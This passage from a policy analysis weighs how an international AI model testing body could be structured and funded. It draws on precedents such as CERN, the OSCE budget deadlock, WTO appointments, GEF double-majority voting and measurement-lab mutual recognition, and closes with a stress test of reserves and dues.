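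Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested several explanations for these exits and found that states were more likely to leave when their political preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when other states had already left. Exits were also associated with how democratic the membership was. Nationalism, which many commentators blame, was not the main explanation. These statistical associations do not prove that one departure causes the next, because two governments may leave one after the other over a shared complaint.

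The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984, and Britain and Singapore followed a year later. All three later returned, Singapore after more than twenty years. The United States left again at the end of 2018, on the same day as Israel. The United States came back in 2023 and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. In 2025, Argentina similarly announced its departure from the World Health Organization about two weeks after the United States did.

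An AI testing body that spanned two blocs would face both of these risks. Its members' preferences would already differ widely, and a bloc leader's departure would put pressure on its allies to leave too. If the body used the UN's scale of dues and Japan followed the United States out, it would lose about 29% of its income.

States that threaten to leave an international body do not always do so. *Exit from International Organizations*, a 2025 book by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas covering 198 states and more than a century, argues that governments often use exit to bargain for changes, and finds that leaving damages a state's reputation. That damage may be smaller for a state in a bloc, because its allies could praise it for leaving a body that includes the rival camp. An AI safety body could make bargaining easier by reviewing its rules every few years, so that an unhappy member could wait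 for the next review instead of leaving. It would still have to refuse demands to change its test results.

### CERN's break with Russia

Some scientific organisations have had to decide how much to keep cooperating with a member or partner government that goes to war. Russia was never a full member of CERN, but it had observer status and an agreement that let its institutes join experiments. CERN's members suspended its observer status in March 2022. In December 2023 they decided not to renew the agreement, which ended on 30 November 2024.

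About 500 scientists at Russian institutes then lost their access, but Russians who worked for institutes in other countries could keep theirs. CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, an international organisation that Russia largely funds. Ukraine objected to this exception. CERN had to find about 40 million Swiss francs, roughly 3% of one year's budget, for upgrade equipment that Russia was supposed to supply.

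CERN's slow timetable helped because it gave other institutes nearly three years to take over Russian work. CERN also sorted scientists by employer, which let it cut official ties without driving away every Russian. The American order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 instead sorted people by nationality.

An AI laboratory could copy CERN's rule for its ordinary work. Security services might object to applying it to secret tests, arguing that a government can pressure a citizen abroad through relatives at home. CERN rarely has this problem, since it publishes its results and does no military research. It also had more time than an AI body might have, because a model's weaknesses could leak within hours.

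### The Arctic Council's pause

The Arctic Council is a forum where the eight countries with Arctic territory work together on the environment and development. It decides by consensus and has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia was chairing the council when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so on 3 March the other seven members stopped attending meetings. In June they restarted about 70 of some 130 projects, choosing those that did not involve Russia.

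Contact with Russia resumed gradually. Norway took over the chair in May 2023, and that August the eight members agreed to let the working groups make decisions in writing. The groups began meeting online in early 2024. At about the same time, Russia suspended its yearly payments to the council until all members returned to full cooperation.

Pausing work with Russia kept the Arctic Council going without forcing anyone to approve of Russia, and Russia kept its seat. But Russia has about half of the Arctic coastline, so leaving out its stations distorts research on how the region is warming. A testing body that paused work with China would have a similar gap, because its testers could no longer examine closed Chinese models or question their developers.

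The council's informality made a partial return easier because ministers did not have to amend a treaty or meet in person. A testing body could prepare for a pause by agreeing in advance which work would continue. Incident warnings and published methods would be the best candidates. Joint tests of secret abilities would probably have to stop.

### An academy takes the American seat

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened near Vienna in 1972 so that scientists from East and West could study shared problems such as energy and pollution. Its members were scientific organisations, not governments. The US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences represented their countries.

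In the early 1980s the Reagan administration stopped paying for American participation, and the National Academy withdrew at the end of 1982. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society, took its place and raised private money, so American and Soviet researchers could keep working together during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War. In the 1980s the institute developed a computer model of acid rain, which European governments later used to negotiate the cuts in sulphur pollution they agreed in 1994.

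The arrangement had limits even then. Britain's Royal Society also left in the early 1980s, because an academy that depends on public grants cannot easily stay when its government stops paying. The Soviet side had no such substitute, since its Academy was a state body, so the institute survived partly because Moscow wanted to stay.

The same imbalance would affect AI testing. If the US government left, an American university or learned society might take over its seat, but China's leading testers work for state institutes and could not stay if the Chinese government ordered them to leave.

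### What technical membership protects

When agencies or academies are the members, specialists can meet without a minister having to defend each meeting. They can keep comparing methods during a diplomatic dispute, and their working relationships may outlast a government. A change of membership can also attract less attention, because an institute can send fewer people for a year without announcing that its country has left.

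This protection is weakest when the agency belongs to the government. CAISI is part of a federal agency, so the president can order it to stop cooperating, just as he ordered officials out of 66 other bodies. A private society would be safer from such an order, but it would still have to obey sanctions and export controls, including any order like the June one on Fable 5. It also could not speak for the government in an emergency or promise that an American developer would fix a dangerous flaw.

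A testing body could ask each member government to name a substitute in advance, such as an academy, to take over some of its rights if the government left. The substitute could keep contributing to methods, training and incident reports, but would have no access to secret test questions. It could hardly afford a large state's dues, so the body would have to charge it much less. The fee would still need to be high enough that other governments were not tempted to leave and let their academies take part at a discount.

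## Who controls the budget

A government can stop an international body's work by refusing to approve the budget or a senior appointment, even while it remains a member and pays its dues. The voting rule determines whether it can do this alone or needs allies. A testing body would also have to decide which models to test, and rivals would probably fight harder over that than over spending, because a bad result could embarrass a named company and its government.

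### Who can pass a budget and who can block one

In the invented example of twelve states, control of the budget depends heavily on the rule. State A pays $40 million of the $120 million budget, state B pays $30 million, and each of the ten smaller states pays $5 million.

| Voting rule | Who can pass a budget | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All twelve, if nobody objects | Any one state |
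| Simple majority of members | Any seven states | Any six states |
| Two-thirds of members | Any eight states | Any five states |
| More than half of votes, weighted by payment | A and B, or A and five smaller states | A and B, or A and four smaller states |
| Double majority: 60% of members and 60% of payments | A and seven smaller states, or B and nine | Any five states, A and B, or A and two smaller states |
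| Two-thirds of a six-seat board: A, B and four groups of smaller states | Any four seats, such as the four groups | Any three seats, such as A, B and one group |

With a simple majority, seven smaller states could approve a budget while paying only 29% of it. The United States has made a similar complaint about the UN. Weighting votes by payment creates the opposite problem, because A and B could then outvote the other ten members, who pay 42%.

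A board of constituencies, on which groups of countries share seats, keeps meetings small but can hide disagreement within a group. If two of the three countries in a group decide how to cast its vote, the third country's opinion has no effect on that vote.

A single vote can decide whether a proposal reaches the required majority. In January 2027 the members of a new treaty on the high seas will hold their first conference, where some decisions need a three-quarters majority. Blocking such a decision would take slightly more than a quarter of the votes. If 26 of the treaty's 104 members voted against a proposal, the other 78 would be exactly three quarters, so blocking it would take 27. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* suggests that African states could block a vote if they made up at least a quarter of the members, but exactly a quarter would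 not be enough. Currently, 22 of the members are African. A testing body's founding agreement should state whether reaching the exact percentage is enough and whether abstentions count.

The same rules have different effects when members choose what to test. Under a simple majority, a camp with seven members could order tests of only the other camp's models. Under consensus, any government could protect its own companies by blocking tests of their models. As with earmarked gifts, it would be safer to let members choose only the types of risk to test for.

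### The OSCE's five years without a budget

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) observes elections and tries to prevent conflicts. Its 57 participating states include the United States, Russia and Ukraine. They adopt the yearly budget by consensus, and after approving one in 2021, they did not agree on another until March 2026.

Consensus lets one state hold up the OSCE's whole budget over a dispute that has little to do with money. Accounts differ on who was responsible for the five-year deadlock. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua blames Russia alone, while journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein's *OSCE adopts annual budget for 2026 after five-year gridlock* (2026) reports that several states used their vetoes. Vindobona's *OSCE Ends Five-Year Budget Deadlock Under Swiss Leadership* (2026) says Russia objected particularly to the OSCE's election monitoring and human rights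 work. Armenia and Azerbaijan had a separate disagreement over the structures that mediated between them. In an OSCE speech in October 2025, Secretary General Feridun Sinirlioğlu thanked both governments for resolving it and urged members to agree on a budget.

In the meantime, the OSCE received monthly allotments based on its 2021 budget of just over €138 million, an average of about €11.5 million a month. This kept it open, but inflation reduced what the money could buy. If prices rise by 5% a year, a frozen budget buys about 22% less after five years. The OSCE also could not update its list of staff posts, which made it harder to respond to new needs, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Presentation of the 2026 Unified Budget Proposal* (2025).

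Some OSCE work has moved to voluntary funding. In 2022 Russia blocked the renewal of the OSCE's project office in Ukraine, and donors paid for a replacement programme. Individual states now fund all OSCE projects in Ukraine outside the common budget, at about €10 million a year. Russia cannot veto this money, but the projects depend on the donors' continued interest. Britain argued in its 2025 statement that core work should stay in the common budget because funding is more predictable there.

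The United States helped end the OSCE's budget deadlock by threatening to leave. SHR Monitor reported that in December 2025 the US representative, Brendan Hanrahan, demanded a cut of at least €15 million to the yearly budget within a year. On 19 March 2026 the states adopted a budget of €123.1 million, about €15 million less than in 2021. It eliminated more than 100 of roughly 2,000 jobs. EU member states (2026) called the proposal far from perfect but preferable to having no budget, and accepted an exceptional use of cash surpluses to help fund it. Russia could still have blocked the deal, even though it owed the OSCE almost €22 million at the end of 2025.

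On 27 November the OSCE states agreed on a budget of €123.2 million for 2027. TASS's *OSCE Permanent Council adopts 2027 budget* (2026) reports that Russia joined the consensus after the drafters took its comments into account, and that spending on the OSCE's humanitarian institutions will stay at the 2026 level. The agreement also required a temporary pay freeze, according to cash.ch's *OSZE-Staaten einigen sich auf Budget für 2027*.

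The consensus rule helped keep the United States and Russia in the OSCE during a war in Europe, but both countries used it to shape the budget. In a body that tests AI models, the equivalent of Russia's demand would be a freeze on the team that studies the most sensitive abilities. The OSCE could also survive on an old budget more easily than a testing body could, because election observers can do much the same work each year, while testers need new tests and usually more computing power as models improve.

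### How one member stopped the WTO's appeals body

Control over appointments can be as powerful as control over money. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for trade between countries, members appointed the seven judges of the Appellate Body by consensus for four-year terms. These judges heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. The United States complained that they exceeded their powers and took too long, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment.

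An appeal at the WTO needed three judges, but only one remained after two terms ended in December 2019. From then on, a government that lost a case could keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal, because there were too few judges to hear it. The rest of the WTO continued to work and to receive its members' dues.

Other members found a partial way around the veto. In 2020 the EU, China and several others set up their own appeals system, which binds only the governments that join it. WTO members have made new rules in a similar way. In March 2026, 66 of them agreed to bring a treaty on electronic commerce into force among themselves while still trying to add it to the WTO's rules, according to the WTO's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force*. Those 66 members account for about 70% of world trade. But an AI group without the United States or China would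 leave out the developers whose models it most needed to test.

A testing body could face the same problem if one member refused to approve a new director. It could let the current director or a deputy stay until the members agreed on a successor. The Appellate Body had a similar rule, which let judges finish their cases after their terms ended. But the judges had adopted it themselves, and the United States objected that only the member governments could extend a judge's service. A testing body should therefore put such a rule in its founding agreement.

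### The Global Environment Facility's double majority

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries, makes it harder for one state to block a decision. It originally used the World Bank's voting system, in which votes depend on each country's share of the bank's capital. Developing countries wanted more democratic decision-making, and the GEF changed its rules in 1994, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025).

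A council of 32 members now approves the work programme and the administrative budget. Developing countries have 16 seats, developed countries have 14, and the countries of central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union have 2. The council first tries to reach consensus. If it fails, any member can demand a formal vote. The proposal then needs the support of 60% of all participating countries, and those countries must have given 60% of the total contributions, according to GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023).

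The GEF has 186 participants, so at least 112 must agree to a decision. Any 75 can block it, even if they have paid very little, and so can a few donors that have together given more than 40% of the money. A council member that represents several countries can cast each country's vote separately, so a minority within the group can still vote differently from the rest.

The GEF counts everything a country has ever contributed. Suppose a country gives 20 of every 100 dollars for ten years and then stops, while the others continue to give 80 a year. Five years after stopping, it still has about 14% of the weight. In a testing body, this rule would favour the founders and leave a large state that joined late with little influence. Counting only the last three years of payments would be fairer to latecomers, but would let a rich state gain influence just before an important vote.

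If a testing body combined the 60% thresholds with the UN's scale of dues, the United States and China would pay 42% between them and could block a budget together, but not alone. The United States and Japan would pay about 29% and would need allies that paid about another 11%. China's partners are mostly poorer, so its camp might find it easier to block a budget by number of members than by share of payments. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 WAICO members. If all of them joined a testing body with 90 members and voted together, they could block any budget. They would probably not always agree, since the list includes Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which also deal with Washington.

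### When unaligned states can decide a vote

Two versions of the twelve-state example show how a double majority can leave the unaligned states powerless or make them decisive. In both, a budget passes only if it has the support of at least 60% of members and those members make at least 60% of payments, which means eight states that together pay at least $72 million of the $120 million.

| Group | First vote: states | First vote: payments | Second vote: states | Second vote: payments |
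|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and its allies | 3 | 50 | 2 | 45 |
| B and its allies | 5 | 50 | 4 | 45 |
| Unaligned | 4 | 20 | 6 | 30 |

In the first vote, each bloc can block the budget because it pays about 42% of it. A's bloc and all four unaligned states have seven votes and pay 70, so they fall short on both measures. B's bloc and the unaligned states have enough votes, with nine, but they also pay only 70. If the two blocs agree, they have eight votes and pay 100, which is enough to pass the budget even if every unaligned state objects, so the unaligned states' votes don't affect the outcome.

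Before the second vote, one smaller state leaves each bloc and becomes unaligned. Each bloc now pays 37.5% and can no longer block a budget by itself. A's bloc and the six unaligned states have eight votes and pay 75, which is enough to pass a budget. B's bloc can also pass one with the unaligned states' support. The two blocs together cannot pass one without unaligned support, because they have only six votes.

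The unaligned states have this power only if they stay together. If one of them refused to support a budget proposed by A's bloc, the budget would fail unless some of B's bloc supported it. Both camps would therefore have a strong reason to pressure individual countries, as Washington has done with Kazakhstan.

The founders could also give the four unaligned states influence by lowering both thresholds to 55%. Either bloc could then pass a budget in the first vote with the support of all four. But this would make it easier to outvote A or B, so they might refuse to join.

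### What is known about WAICO's rules

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council can admit observers and create working groups, according to SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China. Russia's foreign ministry published the founding agreement in November, Клерк.ру reported. The agreement makes China the depositary, which keeps the official text and receives other countries' acceptances.

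Neither account gives WAICO's rules for voting in the council, approving a budget or dividing costs among members. In August Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, wrote in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about how WAICO worked or was funded.

The missing rules could greatly affect how much power China has. If WAICO needed a two-thirds majority of the 37 members on SESEC's list, 25 would have to agree, and the 13 African members could together block a decision. If votes were instead proportional to payments on the UN's scale, China could probably outvote all the others combined, because none of them comes close to its 20% share.

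### Protecting the tests from budget disputes

The simplest protection is a rule that last year's budget continues automatically if members do not agree on a new one. Such a rule kept WIPO working in 2007, but the OSCE's experience shows that the amount should rise with inflation. Otherwise, a member that wanted to weaken the laboratory could block new budgets while inflation reduced the value of the old one.

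A drawback of automatic continuation is that it could keep a laboratory that does poor work open after most members had lost confidence in it, so a two-thirds majority should be able to reduce the budget. Automatic continuation also lets the laboratory spend without making members pay their dues.

Members could also approve the testing programme for several years at once. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors check that countries have destroyed such weapons, plans its budget for two years but still bills its members yearly (OPCW, 2020). A two-year budget halves the number of budget votes at which a government can make demands. An AI body could guarantee a share of its money for each main danger, such as attacks on computer networks, and let its scientists update the tests, because it could not usefully choose individual tests three years ahead.

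The GEF also lets four council members demand a review of a project that they think breaks its rules. The project can then go ahead only if the council finds that it complies. In a testing body, the same procedure could let a minority of members block a test of a model from one of their own countries, so a challenged test should continue unless a majority votes to stop it.

The director also needs protection from individual governments. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government, and a testing body could adopt the same rule. The GEF appoints its chief executive for four years, with one further term allowed, and its council can remove the chief executive only for cause. But a director who hopes for a second term has a reason to please the members, so a single term of six or seven years would be better for a laboratory that has to publish unwelcome results.

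Even an independent director would have little power if members had to approve each finding. The GEF's council approves its periodic reports, which is reasonable for accounts of how it spent public money. A testing body should publish its findings without a vote. Governments and developers could get 30 days before publication to correct errors and repair flaws, and an independent security reviewer could remove details that would help an attacker. Urgent warnings should go out sooner.

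These safeguards would be weak if a simple majority could change them. The GEF requires consensus to change its founding rules, which also makes outdated rules hard to fix. A testing body could require consensus to weaken the director's independence or the right to publish, and a double majority to change how it plans its budget.

### Whether large states would accept these limits

Safeguards that prevent large states from controlling the body may also discourage them from joining. A government might not want to pay for a laboratory that can criticise its most valuable companies over its objections. The United States threatened to leave the OSCE even though it had a veto there, and it would probably be more suspicious of a testing body where others could outvote it. China might also refuse to join if it expected most members to side with Washington.

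The United States and China both joined the GEF even though neither can block a formal vote alone, which is some evidence against this objection. But the GEF's grants for forests and clean energy don't threaten either country's security, and the two countries don't have to show it any advanced technology.

The founders could offer large states a veto over some decisions. For example, no member's dues would rise faster than inflation without its consent. A government could also refuse to let testers examine a closed model from its country, which it can probably do anyway. In return, it could not block the existing budget, choose the director alone or delay a finding beyond the agreed 30 days.

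This compromise would leave gaps in testing, especially of the newest closed models. Letting a large state approve each finding would do more damage, because the rival camp would have little reason to trust the results. If the United States or China insisted on that power, the body would do better to offer that country observer status and keep a full seat open for it.

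## One body, two bodies or a linked system

A testing body that does not let governments approve its findings may have to operate without the United States or China. Its founders could still open it to every country, limit membership to governments that trust one another, or leave the testing to national laboratories and link their results.

A universal body would admit any state and would probably work under the UN. A body of like-minded states could share more secrets, but the other camp would probably build a second one. In a linked system, each country would keep its own laboratory and accept the others' results through mutual recognition. A small common office would check that the results were comparable.

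Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a count of 47 proposals for AI institutions, with purposes ranging from building scientific agreement to enforcing limits. One proposal would create four separate bodies, one each to assess the science, set standards, widen access to AI and reduce its risks. Dividing the work this way helps when members are rivals, because a quarrel over secret tests would not stop the scientists from publishing their yearly report.

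### The case for including everyone

When the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres said every country would now have "a seat at the table of AI". China supported the dialogue and warned against letting AI governance become a game for a "club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls.

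*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, recommends a UN-centred system on practical grounds. It argues that AI models and data cross borders, so no country can escape the risks or contain them with its own rules. A researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one at Cambridge co-led the work, so the idea has some support outside China.

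The best argument for a universal testing body is that governments are more likely to trust findings they helped to produce. Natorski notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI.

CSIS argues that China also has selfish reasons to prefer the UN, because it sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership and gain influence while the United States withdraws. UN-based governance could still be a good idea, but the United States is unlikely to judge China's proposal on its merits alone.

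Speed is a more serious problem. At a UN conference in Geneva in 2026, a participant called for an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. R. David Edelman, a former US official who was there, calls this a powerful idea in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), but doubts that it would work. He says that national governments already struggle to keep up with AI and that international organisations might struggle more. He adds that intergovernmental bodies generally do not invite companies, although companies, not states, invented most of the technology.

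The UN's arrangements are also temporary. Tanner and colleagues report that the General Assembly has given the Global Dialogue a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A laboratory could not hire specialists or sign a lease with a mandate that short.

### The case for a smaller group

The United States is the strongest opponent of a universal body. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS traces this position to the administration's AI Action Plan, which says many international efforts promote burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and are increasingly influenced by China. The administration would rather spread American standards by persuading other countries to adopt American technology.

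President Trump was blunter in September 2026, when he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

None of this amounts to American support for a pooled laboratory among allies. The American testing institute receives only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, so the administration does not seem eager to fund testing even at home. But the American objections apply less to a small group that measures models and makes no rules. Its members would already trust one another with some secrets and could agree quickly, and the United States would not have to fear being outvoted by China's partners.

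In early September all the G20 members, including China and Russia, backed an American approach that favours existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). That position would be compatible with a testing body that publishes results and leaves each government to decide how to respond, but not with one that could block a model's release.

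A like-minded body would probably lead to a rival, which is its main drawback. WAICO could set up a testing unit, and the two bodies might then reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Each camp's public would hear that its own models were safe and the other side's were dangerous. Countries outside both camps would have to choose which body to believe or pay for their own tests. The June order on Anthropic's models also showed that good relations with Washington do not guarantee access to American models, so members might give up a wider audience and still be unable to test the models they most wanted to.

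### The Paris Call

In November 2026 France and Britain made separate proposals that avoid a choice between the UN and a closed group. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 government leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that governments, companies and civil society groups can sign.

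In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They also promise to create a public repository, which could hold testing procedures, benchmarking tools and results. The declaration gives the Network a role in making methods and results more comparable across regions, but it does not provide for a shared laboratory or budget.

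The promises are weakest on the points that matter most to testers. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company can decide that a particular test is not appropriate. The signatories will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth.

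Official accounts differ on who signed. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The shorter list is almost certainly right. The Egyptian news site elbalad.news reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said his country had decided not to sign because it was too early to settle on one approach. The British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions the prime minister's participation but no signature. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the leaders of eight countries joined the meeting. Those eight and France are the nine countries on the Dutch list, so the Dutch government may have copied the list of participants.

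Ten companies signed the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. The United States and China did not sign either, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The EU sent no official representative. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada and France signed. The declaration remains open to new signatories, but for now it commits several leading American developers to a common framework that their own government has not endorsed.

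### The Manchester Compact

Britain is aiming for a larger group. It will chair the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members, including the United States, China, Russia and India, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI does good.

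The third aim would help a testing body most, because it could give outside testers a reason to ask for access in every G20 country. Burnham has also offered other governments the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. His offer would let smaller countries use a good laboratory without paying to build one, but they would depend on Britain's goodwill and on the access that Britain briefly lost in 2026.

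*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Beijing may disagree, since Britain belongs to both Pax Silica and the Network. Washington has shown little interest in new guardrails. The G20 decides by consensus, so the compact will probably contain only what Beijing and Washington can both accept. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

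### The case for linking what exists

A linked system would not require the rivals to share a budget or vote on each other's plans. After the July 2026 dialogue in Geneva, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supported a UN proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives without creating a regulator above them. One participant in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor.

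Costa Rica suggested starting with "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Countries would agree on terms, risk categories, documents, incident reports and methods for testing in several languages. Chatham House considers these steps technical enough to take while political tensions are rising.

Chatham House also says that the approach cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to work best among other countries. This seriously limits its use for testing the most advanced models. Still, both countries have an interest in preventing some of the same disasters. Edelman, who took part in seven years of unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, says that mutual interest rather than trust kept the talks going.

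Even modest talks need preparation. Ryan Hass, who also took part in those talks, recalls that the Biden administration's single official AI dialogue with China went badly because the two sides arrived with different agendas. A permanent joint office could prevent this by settling definitions, test dates and the form of the results before officials met.

### How measurement laboratories accept each other's results

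National measurement institutes have run a system like this since 1999. They keep the standards for mass, length, time and other quantities, and manufacturers rely on their certificates. If a German factory sells an instrument in Brazil, the buyer wants to know that a gram measured in Germany is a gram in Brazil. Without an agreement, each pair of countries would have to compare standards separately.

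The directors of 38 national measurement institutes signed a mutual recognition arrangement, which is not a treaty, in October 1999. Many other institutes have joined since. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, near Paris, coordinates the arrangement with fewer than 100 staff, while the national institutes do most of the measuring. The American and Chinese institutes both take part.

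An institute must show that its certificates are reliable. It first takes part in comparison tests, in which several laboratories measure the same object, or closely matched ones, and report their results with a margin of error. The organisers calculate a reference value and publish how far each laboratory's result was from it. Experts from other institutes also review the institute's procedures and the measurements it says it can make. Once they approve a measurement, it goes into a public database, and the other participants recognise the institute's certificates only for that measurement.

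The results of such comparisons can embarrass the laboratories involved, which is partly why they are useful. After scientists redefined the kilogram in 2019, laboratories in the United States, China, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, together with the International Bureau, compared their ways of producing it. Their results differed too much, so since 2021 the institutes have used an agreed average value instead of each relying on its own. American and Chinese scientists settled this without either country giving up control of a laboratory or revealing secrets.

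### What an equivalent for AI would need

AI laboratories could all run the same public tasks on one open-weight model. Twelve laboratories would need 66 comparisons if they compared themselves in pairs, but with one common model each would run the tasks only once.

Suppose the reference value for a set of hacking tasks is 46%, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. A laboratory reports 52%, with a margin of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the two results should usually differ by no more than √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8 points. They differ by 6, so the organisers would ask the laboratory to explain the difference. A laboratory that reported 49% with the same margin would pass.

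A laboratory that gets a higher score than the others may have found a better way to bring out the model's abilities, whereas one that measures a kilogram too high has made a mistake. Averaging the scores would penalise the best testers and make the model look less dangerous than it is. An AI arrangement should therefore use the highest score that other laboratories can reproduce as its reference value for dangerous abilities, and treat low scores as the main sign of weak testing.

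Recognition would also have to expire quickly, because testers who did well on last year's chatbots may be poor at testing this year's agents. A laboratory that can weigh a kilogram properly this year, by contrast, will probably still be able to do so in five years. A certificate should name the exact version of the model, the tools it could use and the computing power the testers allowed, and a significant update to the model should cancel it. Laboratories might need a new comparison every six months.

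The two camps could hold separate comparisons and connect them through laboratories that take part in both, as measurement institutes often do with regional comparisons. Suppose Singapore scores 2 points above the reference value in the American camp's comparison and 3 points below it in the Chinese camp's. If Singapore tested in the same way both times, the Chinese camp's methods produce scores about 5 points higher than the American camp's. Governments could then adjust for the difference when reading each other's reports. Two or three such laboratories would be safer than one, because a mistake in Singapore would distort the whole link if it were the only connection. The need for these laboratories is a good reason to let some countries belong to both camps.

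Comparisons between laboratories can show that a laboratory is competent but can't show whether it is honest. An American laboratory could test an open model perfectly and then hide a bad result for a closed American model. Measurement institutes have less to gain from cheating, because a false kilogram standard would soon cause trouble for manufacturers in their own country. For closed models, a linked system would need witnesses from another country, perhaps one outside both camps, to watch the test and check the records on site.

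### Which organisations last

In *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2021), Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra used survival analysis to estimate how the features of 150 international organisations affected their risk of ending between 1815 and 2014. The size of the secretariat (the permanent staff) was the only feature they tested that clearly predicted survival. Clauses that make a treaty more flexible had no measurable effect.

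A large staff may help an organisation survive because it can find new tasks, defend the budget and adapt when governments lose interest. But governments may also give more staff to organisations they already want to keep, so hiring another hundred people would not necessarily save a laboratory that its members had stopped supporting.

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2020) covers more than 500 organisations that states have created since 1815, and finds that over a third no longer exist. Her later article, *What kills international organisations?* (2021), identifies outside shocks, such as wars, as a leading immediate cause of their ending. Organisations were more likely to end if they were new, had few members or lacked a strong central structure. A new body of like-minded states would be new and have few members, and might also lack a strong central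 structure.

An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined whether international economic organisations still met regularly and made progress towards their goals, and found that only about half did. Nearly four in ten were what she calls zombies, which keep operating but achieve much less than their founders intended, and about one in ten were dead. The more effective organisations tended to have capable staff who could act without constant interference from members.

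These findings seem to favour a universal body with a large staff over a linked system with a small office. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures is an important exception. It dates from 1875 and has survived two world wars with a small secretariat, probably because national measurement institutes needed its work and had their own budgets. Most of the organisations studied also did not depend on private companies for access to what they examined. If developers stopped giving a large AI testing body new models, it could stop doing useful work within a year, even if it kept its staff and premises for decades.

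Debre and Dijkstra also found that states were more likely to replace an organisation with a successor when its members' preferences diverged or its institutions were weak. An AI body split between two camps might therefore end in a reorganisation. Its founders could prepare by keeping methods and past results in a form that a successor could use.

### A stress test

An invented example shows how each structure would be affected if its largest members stopped paying. The universal body has a yearly budget of $60 million. State A pays 22%, its rival B pays 20%, ten other states together pay 40%, and a levy on companies brings in the remaining 18%. The body also has a $30 million reserve. The like-minded body has the same budget but no reserve. It excludes B and relies on voluntary contributions, half of which come from A. The linked system has a common office that costs $6 million a year,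 and members split that cost in the same shares as in the universal body.

| Structure | If A stops paying | If A and B both stop |
|---|---|---|
| Universal body | Loses $13.2 million a year; the reserve lasts about 27 months | Loses $25.2 million a year; the reserve lasts about 14 months |
| Like-minded body | Loses $30 million at once | The same, because B never joined |
| Linked system | The office loses $1.3 million a year, and the system loses A's laboratories | The office loses $2.5 million a year, and the system loses both countries' laboratories |

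The universal body does better than the like-minded one largely because of its reserve. If the like-minded body also had a $30 million reserve, it could cover A's missing half for a year. Without a reserve, the universal body would have to cut its spending by 22% immediately. Founders who prefer a smaller group could therefore make it much safer by building a reserve and limiting how much A pays.

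The 27-month estimate also depends on the levy continuing. If three quarters of the levy came from companies in A, and A stopped them from paying as well, the body would lose $21.3 million a year and its reserve would last only about 17 months. If the body instead kept the levy and cut its spending by $6 million a year from the first month, the yearly gap would fall from $13.2 million to $7.2 million and the reserve would last about 50 months. Directors may be slow to make early cuts because they look like an admission that A is not coming back.

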